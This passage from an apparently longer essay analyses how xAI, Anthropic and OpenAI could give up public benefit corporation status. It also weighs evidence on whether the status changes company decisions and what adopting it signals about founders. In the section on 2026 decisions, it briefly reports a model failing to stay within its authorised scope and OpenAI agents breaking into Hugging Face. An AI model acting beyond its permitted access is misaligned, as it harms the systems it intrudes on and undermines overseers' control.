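Giving up benefit corporation status may also have made xAI's later merger with SpaceX easier. A Nevada benefit corporation needs approval from two-thirds of every class and series of shares for any merger that would end its status, and for a sale of nearly all its property outside the normal course of business. xAI's investors lost that protection 21 months before the merger. They kept any voting rights they had under ordinary corporate law and their own contracts, but a small class of shareholders could no longer use chapter 78B to hold up the deal.

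## How easily could Anthropic or OpenAI give up the status?

Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to end the company's PBC status at a stockholder meeting, unless its charter requires more than Delaware law does. The board would have to propose the change first, which would normally require the support of at least one director the Trust helped choose. OpenAI Group would need written approval from the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware law once made it harder to give up PBC status, but the legislature repealed those rules before either company adopted it.

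### The supermajorities Delaware repealed

When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90 percent of every class of its stock to become one. A PBC needed two-thirds of every class to turn back. Nonvoting shares could vote on either change. A stockholder who opposed becoming a PBC could also make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. The legislature seems to have been more concerned with protecting investors from an unwanted conversion than with protecting the public from the loss of a PBC.

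In 2015, Delaware lowered the vote required to become a PBC to two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote, and stopped counting class by class. Giving up the status required the same two-thirds vote. Delaware repealed both requirements in 2020. A PBC can now give up the status the way any Delaware corporation changes its charter, with approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. A class of stock votes separately only if the change harms that class's own rights or the charter gives it a separate vote.

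The table applies each version of the law to the shares Anthropic has now.

| Law | To enter | To leave | What leaving would take at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90 percent of every class | Two-thirds of every class | The founders, the Trust, and two-thirds each of Classes A, E and N |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | The founders' Class F share and about a third of Class A |
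| Since 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock | The founders' Class F share alone |

Under the 2013 law, Anthropic's Trust could have vetoed giving up the status, because its single Class T share is its own class of stock. But Anthropic was founded in 2021 and OpenAI Group in 2025, so neither had to meet the old voting thresholds. Either company could write those thresholds into its charter, since Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does.

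### Three ways out

The simplest route is to amend the charter by deleting the public purpose and the statement that the company is a PBC.

A PBC can also merge into an ordinary company, including an empty one it has just set up. The stockholders swap their shares for shares in that company, which has no public purpose. This too now requires approval from only the board and a majority of the voting stock, rather than the two-thirds required until 2020.

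The third route is to move to another state. Until 2022, a Delaware company that wanted to convert directly into another state's corporation needed every stockholder to agree. A majority is now enough, and Tesla used this route to move to Texas in 2024. The new state's law then governs the company, which can choose whether to adopt that state's version of the benefit corporation.

A charter that protects its purpose clause only against amendment therefore leaves two other ways to change it. OpenAI's lawyers appear to have anticipated this, because one of the Foundation's approval rights covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise."

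Directors who propose giving up PBC status must still balance the public's interests when they make that decision. The safe harbour would probably protect them if a stockholder sued, and once the company had given up the status, the duty would no longer apply to later decisions.

### Counting the votes at Anthropic

If Anthropic's founders wanted to delete the purpose clause in 2028 because they thought it deterred a partner they needed, they would first need the board's approval. That takes four of the seven votes at a full meeting, so at least one would have to come from the Trust's three directors or from the seventh director, whom both sides must accept. If the trustees heard about the plan in time, they could replace any of the Trust's directors who was wavering.

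An empty board seat would make this easier. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post about the charter in force shortly before the listing, reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tied board vote. If both were still true in 2028, Dario Amodei could break a three-to-three tie, and the founders wouldn't need a vote from any of the Trust's directors.

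The proposal would then go to the stockholders. The Class F share would carry 50.1 percent of the total votes, so the founders would win even if every owner of Class A stock voted against them.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F share, so the other three could vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, against giving up the status and still lose. Six people could be enough to make the change: four founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are also directors, and two more directors. If the founders couldn't reach a majority, the Class F share would follow the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Public investors would then decide whether Anthropic kept its public purpose.

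By default, the Trust would have no vote of its own on giving up the status. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust's Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and deleting the purpose clause wouldn't take away the Trust's right to elect directors.

The count would change if Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold for this amendment. Employees vote through their Class E stock on what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections", and if the purpose clause is among them, the founders would also need employees' votes. Founder LLC requires more than a simple majority of its members for some decisions, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, and this could be one of them. An earlier charter gives little reason to expect a higher threshold. It required a special vote to change the provisions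 on the Trust's stock and the amendment rule itself, but not the public purpose, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

Once the Class F share expires, holders of a majority of Class A stock could approve giving up public benefit corporation status. Those investors would have more to gain from dropping the public benefit purpose than founders who have given most of their shares away. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust's directors could still block the change.

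### Removing the Trust instead

A founder or investor who wanted Anthropic to chase profit might leave its PBC status in place and remove the Trust instead, which would achieve more because the balancing duty requires so little. Stockholders would then choose all the directors, though the directors would still have to consider the public. If Anthropic gave up PBC status but kept the Trust, the Trust would still elect directors, but they would owe their duties to stockholders and could serve the public only as a means to profit.

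The published thresholds for overriding the Trust come from different versions of the charter and are easy to mix up. The version that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 gave stockholders two ways to change the Trust's powers. Until November 2025, they needed either 75 percent of the general vote or majorities of three separate groups: the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock and the rest of the voting preferred stock. After that date, the first way required 85 percent of the general vote, and the second required 75 percent of the founders' stock, half of the Series A and 75 percent of the other voting preferred.

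Both routes also required the approval of 75 percent of the board. On a board of seven that means six votes, so at least two of the three directors appointed solely by the Trust would have had to agree to weaken it. This protected the Trust much more strongly than anything in the same charter protected the public purpose.

Loops read the charter as amended a few weeks before the listing and found no clause that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. AI Lab Watch had found similar terms in the older charter. One clause seemed to protect the Trust as long as it kept its share, and another set out the vote needed to change its powers. Neither writer claims to be a corporate lawyer, and both suspect that the override is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic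 hasn't published.

Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the listing has changed who holds this power, because the old thresholds gave preferred investors a say and the new arrangement relies on staff. Staff may be less swayed by the prospect of a higher share price, since their votes come mostly from stock pledged to charity, but they also work for the founders. Class E expires when Class F does, so this way of overruling the Trust would end or pass to someone else after the founders leave.

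### What OpenAI would need

OpenAI Group's directors can't end its PBC status without the Foundation. Under the memorandum signed with the California Department of Justice, the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to amend the charter article that states its mission. It also needs approval to sell the company or its material assets, to change its governance guidelines, and, with some exceptions, to create new stock whose holders can vote on directors.

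The other stockholders together hold far more of the stock than an ordinary amendment needs, but the Foundation could still refuse the change and remove the directors who proposed it.

OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of both states. California's 21 days' notice counts as filed only if it contains all the required information, so a vague letter wouldn't start the notice period. California's attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

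Since none of this gives him a veto, he would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were betraying its charitable mission, and he would have three weeks to prepare. But OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum before dropping the status, because California must agree in writing to end the memorandum.

The mission-only clause has less explicit protection. The memorandum requires the company's charter to contain the clause, but the memorandum's list of changes that need the Foundation's approval doesn't mention it by name. If the directors deleted only this clause and kept the PBC status, California could argue that OpenAI had broken the memorandum. OpenAI might reply that it had promised only to include the clause when it restructured. The Foundation could also replace the board.

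The larger weakness is that the Foundation's approval rights last only while it holds its special class of stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock. Because that board overlaps so heavily with the company's, mostly the same people might consider a proposal to end the status on both boards, and it would be up to the attorneys general to object.

### The case for an exit

Some scholars think Anthropic was right to make its Trust removable. The 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which EIN Presswire summarises under the same title, warns about "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors but don't answer to them or share in the profits. It accepts the usual complaint that such guardians might do too little, but adds that they can also do too much, and hurt both the investors and the cause they are supposed to protect.

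Its main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a set of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because they thought sales there were inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the manufacturer to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they were trying to prevent.

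OpenAI's nonprofit board is the second example. It fired Sam Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety, and took him back after 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors came under pressure to resign, and several of the researchers best known for caring about safety later left to start competing companies. The paper concludes that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. It finds that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of a repeat, and recommends that any company installing guardians in future adopt Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a supermajority end the Trust.

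Two disasters are not much to generalise from, especially as, by the writers' count, only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind. Unilever also had other troubles at the time, including a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute can't explain all of its losses. In both cases the guardians failed because somebody stronger overruled them. Unilever bypassed the directors, and OpenAI's staff and investors forced the board to retreat. One could just as well conclude that the guardians needed more power, or better judgment about when to use it.

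Stockholders would be most likely to use the kill switch just after the trustees had blocked something very profitable, which is when a promise to put safety first is supposed to hold. Trustees who know this may give way before anyone calls a vote. The paper counts this deterrence as a benefit, on the assumption that guardians will overreach, but it is a defect if they are more likely to be too timid.

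A company should probably be able to give up the status, but the decision should belong to people who wouldn't profit from it. An irrevocable structure could trap a company with foolish trustees or a mission that no longer makes sense, and nobody writing a charter in 2021 could have foreseen what AI would look like in 2040. That is a good reason to let someone change the structure, but not to let the founders do it alone, since they are among the people it is supposed to restrain.

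By that standard, OpenAI's PBC status is the hardest of the three to give up, because a charity must approve and state officials can challenge its decision. Anthropic's is the second hardest. Its founders can win the stockholder vote, but they normally also need the support of a director the Trust helped choose, and a listed company must tell its stockholders about such a vote in advance. xAI had to meet the highest voting threshold, but it didn't need approval from anyone without a financial stake in the company, and the public didn't notice when it gave up the status.

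| Rank, hardest first | Company | Board | Stockholders | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Group | A majority of directors, all of whom the Foundation appoints | A majority of the voting stock | The Foundation's written approval; 21 days' notice to California |
| 2 | Anthropic | Four of seven at a full meeting, normally including one whom the Trust elected or nominated | A majority, which the Class F share supplies unless the charter requires more | Public disclosure before the vote |
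| 3 | xAI, until May 2024 | A majority of directors | Two-thirds of every class and series | None |

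## Has the status changed what companies do?

Benefit status helps the public only if it changes decisions while a company has it. Most research on benefit corporations measures charters, funding or paperwork, so it provides little evidence about decisions, and there is little evidence about AI companies. In 2026, one PBC loosened a safety promise and another shelved a risky model, but an ordinary corporation also delayed a model over safety.

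### What the charters promise

Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the charters of 14 Delaware PBCs. Four were the only PBCs then listed on a stock exchange, and the other ten were the largest funded by venture capital. The two law professors thought that in almost every case a stockholder could not use the stated purpose to check on the company. For example, Lemonade wants to be "the world's most loved insurance company" but doesn't specify by whom, and the software company Veeva promises to help make the industries it serves more productive.

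The only purpose that looked measurable to them was "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds," which belonged to MPower, the lender in *Drakes Landing*. When MPower's stockholders later sued its directors, they alleged nothing about students. A clear purpose is of little use in court if the people who can sue are worried about something else.

Fisch and Solomon also describe what particular companies have done. Lemonade donated $631,000 in 2019, about 1 percent of its revenue, which they consider small compared with what traditional insurers give. They also cite a survey in which America's 300 largest companies gave about 1 percent of their pretax profits. But 1 percent of revenue is usually much more than 1 percent of profit, and Lemonade had no profit. Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, gives 5 percent of its profits to the arts and to fighting inequality, yet it opposed its employees'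 campaign for a union, which they won by 46 votes to 37. Its charter doesn't help anyone decide whether the donations make up for opposing the union.

Fisch and Solomon's two longer case studies, Etsy and Ben & Jerry's, concern companies that weren't PBCs at the time. Etsy went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp. After disappointing results, its investors grew impatient, and the board replaced the chief executive and laid off 8 percent of the staff. Etsy later gave up its certification. Fisch and Solomon take this as evidence that market forces can easily take over a PBC, but Etsy had no public purpose in its charter, so its case can't show whether one would have helped.

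Ben & Jerry's used to give 7.5 percent of its pretax profits to charity. In 2015, long after buying the company, Unilever gave the Ben & Jerry's foundation $2.8 million, about half a percent of Ben & Jerry's revenue. At a pretax profit margin of 7 percent, the two formulas produce almost the same donation, so the smaller percentage doesn't by itself show that giving fell steeply.

Fisch and Solomon acknowledge that their sample is small and may not be representative. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, compared the charters of 19 PBCs that are or were listed with those of ordinary companies of similar size. Some of the PBCs had added several clauses to strengthen their commitment, some had added none, and most fell in between. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to add such clauses, so a weak charter may reflect a lawyer's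 inexperience more than a founder's insincerity. That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic or OpenAI, which could afford specialists and added a good deal to what the statute provides. But Dammann studied charters, and even a strong clause may not change a company's decisions.

### What investors expect

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examines all 295 Delaware PBCs that raised early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. Together they raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms, which have a duty to make money for their own investors. The investments were slightly smaller than those in ordinary start-ups. PBCs that sold to consumers raised more on average than those that didn't, which could mean that some companies adopt the status because it appeals to shoppers. The study calls this practice "purpose washing", but also considers other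 explanations for the difference. It concludes that PBC status was secondary for investors.

Those investors' willingness to fund PBCs suggests that they expected the companies to behave much like any others. If they had expected PBCs to sacrifice a lot of profit, they would probably have stayed away or demanded a much lower price. They could have been wrong, and the study doesn't cover what the companies did with the money.

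*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) covers a much larger sample, every PBC registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, which is more than 6,000 companies. Within three years of their founding, 11.2 percent of PBC start-ups had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6 percent of typical Delaware start-ups. Of the companies that converted to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment. Venture capital firms can usually veto such a change, so they evidently didn't mind it. The PBCs also did at least as well as comparable companies when their early investors cashed out.

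Chen and Mezzanotti think investors' values explain much of this. Funds with a stated social aim were more likely to back PBCs. Investment in local PBCs also fell after some states restricted their public pension funds to considering only financial returns. On this view, the status helps founders and investors with similar values find each other. Such investors might well tolerate a costly decision made for the public's benefit, but they might do the same at an ordinary company. Chen and Mezzanotti also warn that a PBC may not operate any differently from a standard company.

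It also cites Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025), who found that after Nevada reduced the priority of shareholders' interests, the affected listed companies had weaker governance and invested less. The state made this change, whereas founders choose benefit status themselves, so the finding is better evidence that a legal duty can change how companies behave. But it gives no reason to think that the public gains when directors answer less to shareholders.

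### Do companies obey the reporting rules?

Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, tested whether benefit corporations published the reports that state law required. Of 123 formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, 100 were still active in July 2014, and he searched their websites for reports. He tried to contact the 24 that had no website within a single week, so that word would not spread and prompt anyone to rush out a report.

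He had expected 30 to 60 percent of the companies to comply, but only 8 percent did. Of the companies without websites, 22 never answered and two admitted they had produced no report. Leaving out those 22 raises the rate only to about 10 percent.

By that standard, xAI's missing reports were normal and Anthropic's published ones are unusual. Murray's result is good evidence that companies ignore a duty nobody enforces. One company told him it had no revenue yet, apparently unaware that the law made no exception for companies without revenue. But a company's reporting, or lack of it, is not a reliable measure of how much good it does.

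More recent work has similar limits. Rocca, Veneziani and colleagues (2026), in *Benefit Corporations*, surveyed 118 Italian companies with the status. They found that the companies disclosed their social impact unevenly, worried that some might be picking flattering measures, and called for common standards, closer supervision and penalties. Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, followed Californian companies from their formation in 2012 or 2013 until 2025 and found slightly lower survival rates among benefit corporations. A company could fail because it put the public first or because it sold a bad product, so survival rates can't settle the question either.

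B Lab, the form's original promoter, says in *The rise of benefit corporations* that the law "doesn’t mandate or enforce high standards of behavior." *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review article, is more hopeful, arguing that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. That is probably true, but such boards might do the same at an ordinary company.

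### Three AI companies compared

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute published a study of whether legal structure affects how AI companies behave. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and now a PBC, so the study can also compare structures over time. It describes each structure, assesses the companies' practices against their missions, and looks for ways to hold them to those missions.

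All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", putting financial interest first in any conflict. According to the study, this is because AI costs so much that the companies can't risk disappointing investors. Anthropic alone had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Announcing the study in *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) adds that stock market listings will weaken the companies' incentives to put their missions first, but give activist shareholders and securities law more influence over the companies.

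This conclusion combines a modest claim with a bolder one. The modest claim is that structure alone doesn't force a company to follow its mission. The wording of Delaware's statute supports this, and one PBC that put profit first would be enough to show it. The bolder claim is that financial interest always prevails, which a single exception would refute. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee requested delays, and these may be such an exception. Lévesque could answer that avoiding a disaster is also good business, but if every cautious decision counts as long-term self-interest, no decision could count as evidence against the claim.

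Three companies are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. If ordinary companies chose profit in 80 percent of hard decisions and PBCs in only 60 percent, the difference would matter a great deal when the decisions concern dangerous models. But a researcher who looked at one hard decision at each of two PBCs would still find that both chose profit 36 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if the status had no effect. Finding that both chose profit would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the status has no effect. Looking at more decisions would help, but decisions by the same few leaders aren't independent.

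Another comparison is slightly more favorable to the PBCs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. Anthropic has the best overall grade and leads in five of the six areas, while OpenAI leads in risk assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, but Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation. The institute also assesses companies' structure and mandate, so a benefit charter may raise a company's grade without changing what the company does.

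### Three decisions of 2026

Anthropic made the first decision when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it wrote for itself about developing dangerous models. Under a new version, in force from 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

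PBC status allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause but didn't require it to. An ordinary company's board could have done the same, because the promise was in a company policy and not in the charter. Anthropic's directors could defend the change on public grounds, since a pause by one company might let a less careful rival take the lead. A director who cared only about revenue would have voted the same way, so we can't tell from the decision which motive prevailed. But a promise to pause most threatens a company's competitive position when rivals are close, and Anthropic dropped its promise under those conditions. If the promise had been in the charter, removing it would have required a stockholder vote.

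By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The default balancing duty would have allowed either choice. If the question reached the directors, the mission-only clause barred them from approving the release for the sake of revenue. The company also had strong commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses want an AI agent that might exceed its instructions with access to their files, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The clause may have helped someone inside the company win the argument, but an ordinary company in the same position might well have shelved the model too.

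Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, an ordinary corporation without benefit status, had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had a reason to publicise the delay, since he was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. But if his account is accurate, a company can delay a model for safety without any public purpose in its charter.

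| Decision | Did benefit status require it? | Could an ordinary company have done it? | What would show that the status mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its pause promise | No | Yes | A director or trustee who opposed the change because of the charter's purpose |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No, though the mission-only clause ruled out releasing it for revenue | Yes | Minutes in which directors refused to discuss revenue because of the clause |
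| Meta delays a Muse model | Meta doesn't have the status | Yes, and one did | Nothing, but it shows what happens without the status |

A better test would be a decision where the safer option clearly hurt the company even in the long run, because only a PBC's board could lawfully choose it. Neither delay was clearly such a decision, because an accident could have hurt OpenAI or Meta more than waiting did.

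### Who has cited the public purpose?

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's, which Fisch and Solomon say was by then a PBC owned by Unilever, announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories because such sales were "inconsistent with our values". This comes close to an example of the status changing what a company does, but the company cited its values rather than a purpose in its charter, and the chair of its independent board said publicly that the board hadn't approved the statement.

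Among AI companies, Anthropic came similarly close when it told investors that safety was one reason for not building image and video generators. But a company with limited computing power might also have skipped those products to concentrate on more profitable ones.

In *Drakes Landing*, the benefit statute affected the court's reasoning only by helping to excuse the directors, and the purpose of lending to poor students played no part in the result. The attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on OpenAI's mission when they negotiated its restructuring, but they did so because they supervise charities, not because of PBC law.

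Directors may cite the public purpose more often than outsiders know. Kolter's testimony about the delays at OpenAI became public only because Musk had sued. A future lawsuit could show whether Anthropic's directors discuss the company's public purpose when they decide on a release, or only when they write the annual report.

### What else could explain the conduct

Founders can affect a company's decisions more than its legal form does. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes and could delay Muse without worrying that investors would replace him. Anthropic's founders have similar protection through the Class F share. If both companies are careful, it may be because their leaders can displease stockholders without being replaced, but that protection would also let them be careless.

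Regulatory pressure also complicates the comparison. OpenAI shelved its model while two attorneys general were supervising its parent, and California sued it seven weeks later. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful whatever its charter requires. The supervision stems from OpenAI's history as a charity, so other PBCs can't be assumed to face the same pressure.

Customers can encourage caution or discourage it. A bank may pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably, but some users want one that answers every question. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press, in the report on Boston 25 News, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become much more cautious about dangerous questions. She wondered whether the companies would rethink those guardrails as they faced more competition from open Chinese models. Such competition would be a fairly good test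 of public benefit status, because caution would then lose them customers.

Companies also want to look responsible. Google and Microsoft, both ordinary corporations, regularly publish updates on their efforts to develop AI responsibly, according to the same report. A PBC may make a safety announcement for the same reason, especially after an embarrassing accident.

The effect of PBC status is hardest to separate from the effect of the kind of founder who chooses it. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, reports that only a small minority of AI companies choose a structure that does so. That is more than the roughly 1 percent of new Delaware corporations that Chen and Mezzanotti found had become PBCs since 2013, though the two counts cover different kinds of company. Founders in such a small group probably differ from the rest before they choose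 the structure. Some may care more about the public, or about appearing to. If their companies later behave better than average, the founders' values could explain it as well as the charter could.

Researchers could reduce this problem by studying companies that changed their form but kept their leaders. Veeva is one candidate, because it had been publicly traded for more than seven years when it became a PBC in 2021. But its stated purpose is to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which a growing software company would do anyway. OpenAI has a more demanding purpose, and it kept Sam Altman as chief executive when it restructured in October 2025. But its models became much more dangerous over the following year, so comparing its caution before and after the restructuring would mostly measure the change in the technology.

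## What does adopting the status reveal about a founder's beliefs?

A founder's choice of PBC status may be evidence of what she believes, even if the status hardly changes what her company does. But it is weak evidence that she thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, because the status is easy to adopt and she could want it for several other reasons. Of the three companies' choices, Anthropic's in 2021 is the most informative and OpenAI's in 2025 the least.

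### How an action can be evidence of a belief

How strongly adopting the status indicates a founder's belief depends on how much more often founders adopt it when they hold that belief than when they don't. For example, someone who leaves home with an umbrella probably expects rain, but if he carries one every day, you can't infer the forecast from it.

That comparison is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an action if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule uses it to update an estimate:

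odds after seeing the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Suppose a founder counts as fearing catastrophe if she puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent or more. Suppose also that 80 percent of founders who fear catastrophe adopt the benefit form, as do 50 percent of other founders, and that an observer starts out 30 percent confident that a particular founder fears it. If she adopts the form, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 50, or 1.6. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 (30 to 70) by 1.6 gives odds of about 0.69, or a probability of 41 percent, so the observer should still think it more likely than not that she doesn't fear catastrophe.

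On the same assumptions, choosing an ordinary company would be stronger evidence of a founder's beliefs than choosing a PBC. Of the founders who fear catastrophe, 20 percent would choose an ordinary company, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The ratio would therefore be 0.4, and the estimated probability that the founder fears catastrophe would fall from 30 percent to 15 percent.

All these figures are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table keeps the starting estimate at 30 percent.

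| Founders who fear catastrophe and adopt (assumed) | Other founders who adopt (assumed) | Likelihood ratio | 30 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 30% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| 10% | 2% | 5 | 68% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 24% |

Adopting the status is strong evidence that a founder fears catastrophe when founders without that fear rarely adopt it. If 10 percent of founders who fear catastrophe adopt it, compared with 2 percent of other founders, adoption is still fairly good evidence of fear, even though most fearful founders choose something else. If those rates are 60 and 80 percent, adoption is evidence against fear. That could happen if the most worried founders thought the status too weak and set up nonprofits instead.

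How much the status changes an observer's estimate also depends on where that estimate starts. Leaders of all three companies have publicly warned of catastrophe, so an observer might start at 90 percent. A likelihood ratio of 1.6 would then raise the estimate only to 94 percent.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an action can distinguish one kind of person from another. In its example, an employer can't tell how productive applicants are until after hiring them. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Education doesn't change how much anyone produces, but the less productive workers have to spend twice as much money and effort to get the same amount of it.

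Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. The more productive workers spend 0.75 on education and keep 1.25, so they study. The others would spend 1.5 and keep 0.5, so they don't, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If he asked for only half a unit, the less productive workers would study too, because they would keep 1.5, and he could no longer tell who was more productive.

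Adopting PBC status would be good evidence that a founder fears catastrophe if a founder who cares only about profit would find the status much more burdensome. That would be the case if it forced companies to put safety ahead of profit, which the founder who fears catastrophe wants to do anyway. But the balancing duty requires little more than considering the public, and both founders pay about the same legal fees, write the same reports and face the same questions from investors.

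Cheap talk, a message the sender gives up nothing to send, is at the other extreme. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a model in which a well-informed sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), gives a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose a founder's concern about catastrophe could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and she wants a recruit to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. She can then credibly tell him only whether it is above or below 0.3. He can't learn anything from her if she wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, or if she wants him to take the job whatever she believes.

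Mission statements are close to cheap talk, meaning claims a founder can make just as easily without believing them. Google DeepMind says its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", as Lévesque notes, yet it has no benefit charter. Adopting a charter is a little harder than publishing a slogan, but perhaps not by enough to reveal much more about a founder's beliefs. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the disincentive to misreport shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to one with no disincentive.

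A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to make a signal costly, and three of them apply fairly easily to the benefit form. A founder can tie her hands by making a public commitment that would embarrass her if she broke it. She can pay a sunk cost at the start, which here is mostly lawyers' fees. Or she can accept instalment costs, such as the regular reports. The fourth, a reducible cost, is one she pays at once but can recover later, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret. An expensive testing laboratory would probably be a stronger signal of concern about dangerous models than PBC status, since it is much less useful to a founder who doesn't plan to test them.

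Breaking a public commitment is embarrassing only if somebody notices. xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status and its reputation barely suffered for more than a year, so the commitment can't have constrained Musk much.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard a signal is to fake, how its context changes its meaning, and how that meaning shifts over time. Public benefit corporation status is an easy signal to fake, because a company can adopt it without doing any more safety testing. Its meaning has probably also shifted, since a founder who chose it in 2021 had few AI companies to copy, while one who chose it in 2023 could copy Anthropic.

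### The three beliefs behind a precaution

A founder who adopts PBC status to prevent a catastrophe probably believes all of the following:

- an AI catastrophe is likely enough to worry about;
- pressure for profit will later tempt her company to take risks that it shouldn't;
- this legal form would help the company resist.

Only the first of these is a belief about catastrophe, and people can hold the others without it. The founders of a company that lends to poor students might expect investors to push them towards richer borrowers and hope that a public purpose would help them refuse. A founder who is terrified of AI might still forgo the status, either because she trusts herself and her investors to stay careful or because she has read Delaware's statute and decided that the status isn't worth the trouble.

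Adoption therefore supports the catastrophe belief only through the other two beliefs. The worked example assumed that 80 percent of founders who fear catastrophe adopt the form. For example, 75 percent of them might expect to be tempted, and 80 percent of those might think the form would help, so 60 percent would adopt it as a precaution. If half of the remaining 40 percent adopted it for unrelated reasons, as other founders do, the total would be 80 percent.

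If only 20 percent of those who expect temptation think the form would help, 15 percent adopt it as a precaution. The total adoption rate then falls to 57.5 percent and the likelihood ratio to 1.15, so the observer's estimate rises only from 30 percent to 33 percent. Founders with good lawyers have the most reason to doubt that the form would help, so their adopting it may be especially poor evidence that they fear catastrophe.

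A founder who adopts PBC status purely as a precaution may still think catastrophe unlikely, just as few people who buy a $20 smoke alarm expect a fire. Suppose a founder would pay $1 trillion to avert an AI catastrophe and thinks the status would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. If the status costs her $50 million in fees and lost investment, it is worth having as long as she puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.5 percent. If it cost $5 billion, she would need to put the chance above 50 percent. Adopting the status can therefore show that a founder takes the danger seriously even if it costs her little, but it can show that she thinks catastrophe probable only if it costs her a lot.

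### Other reasons to adopt the form

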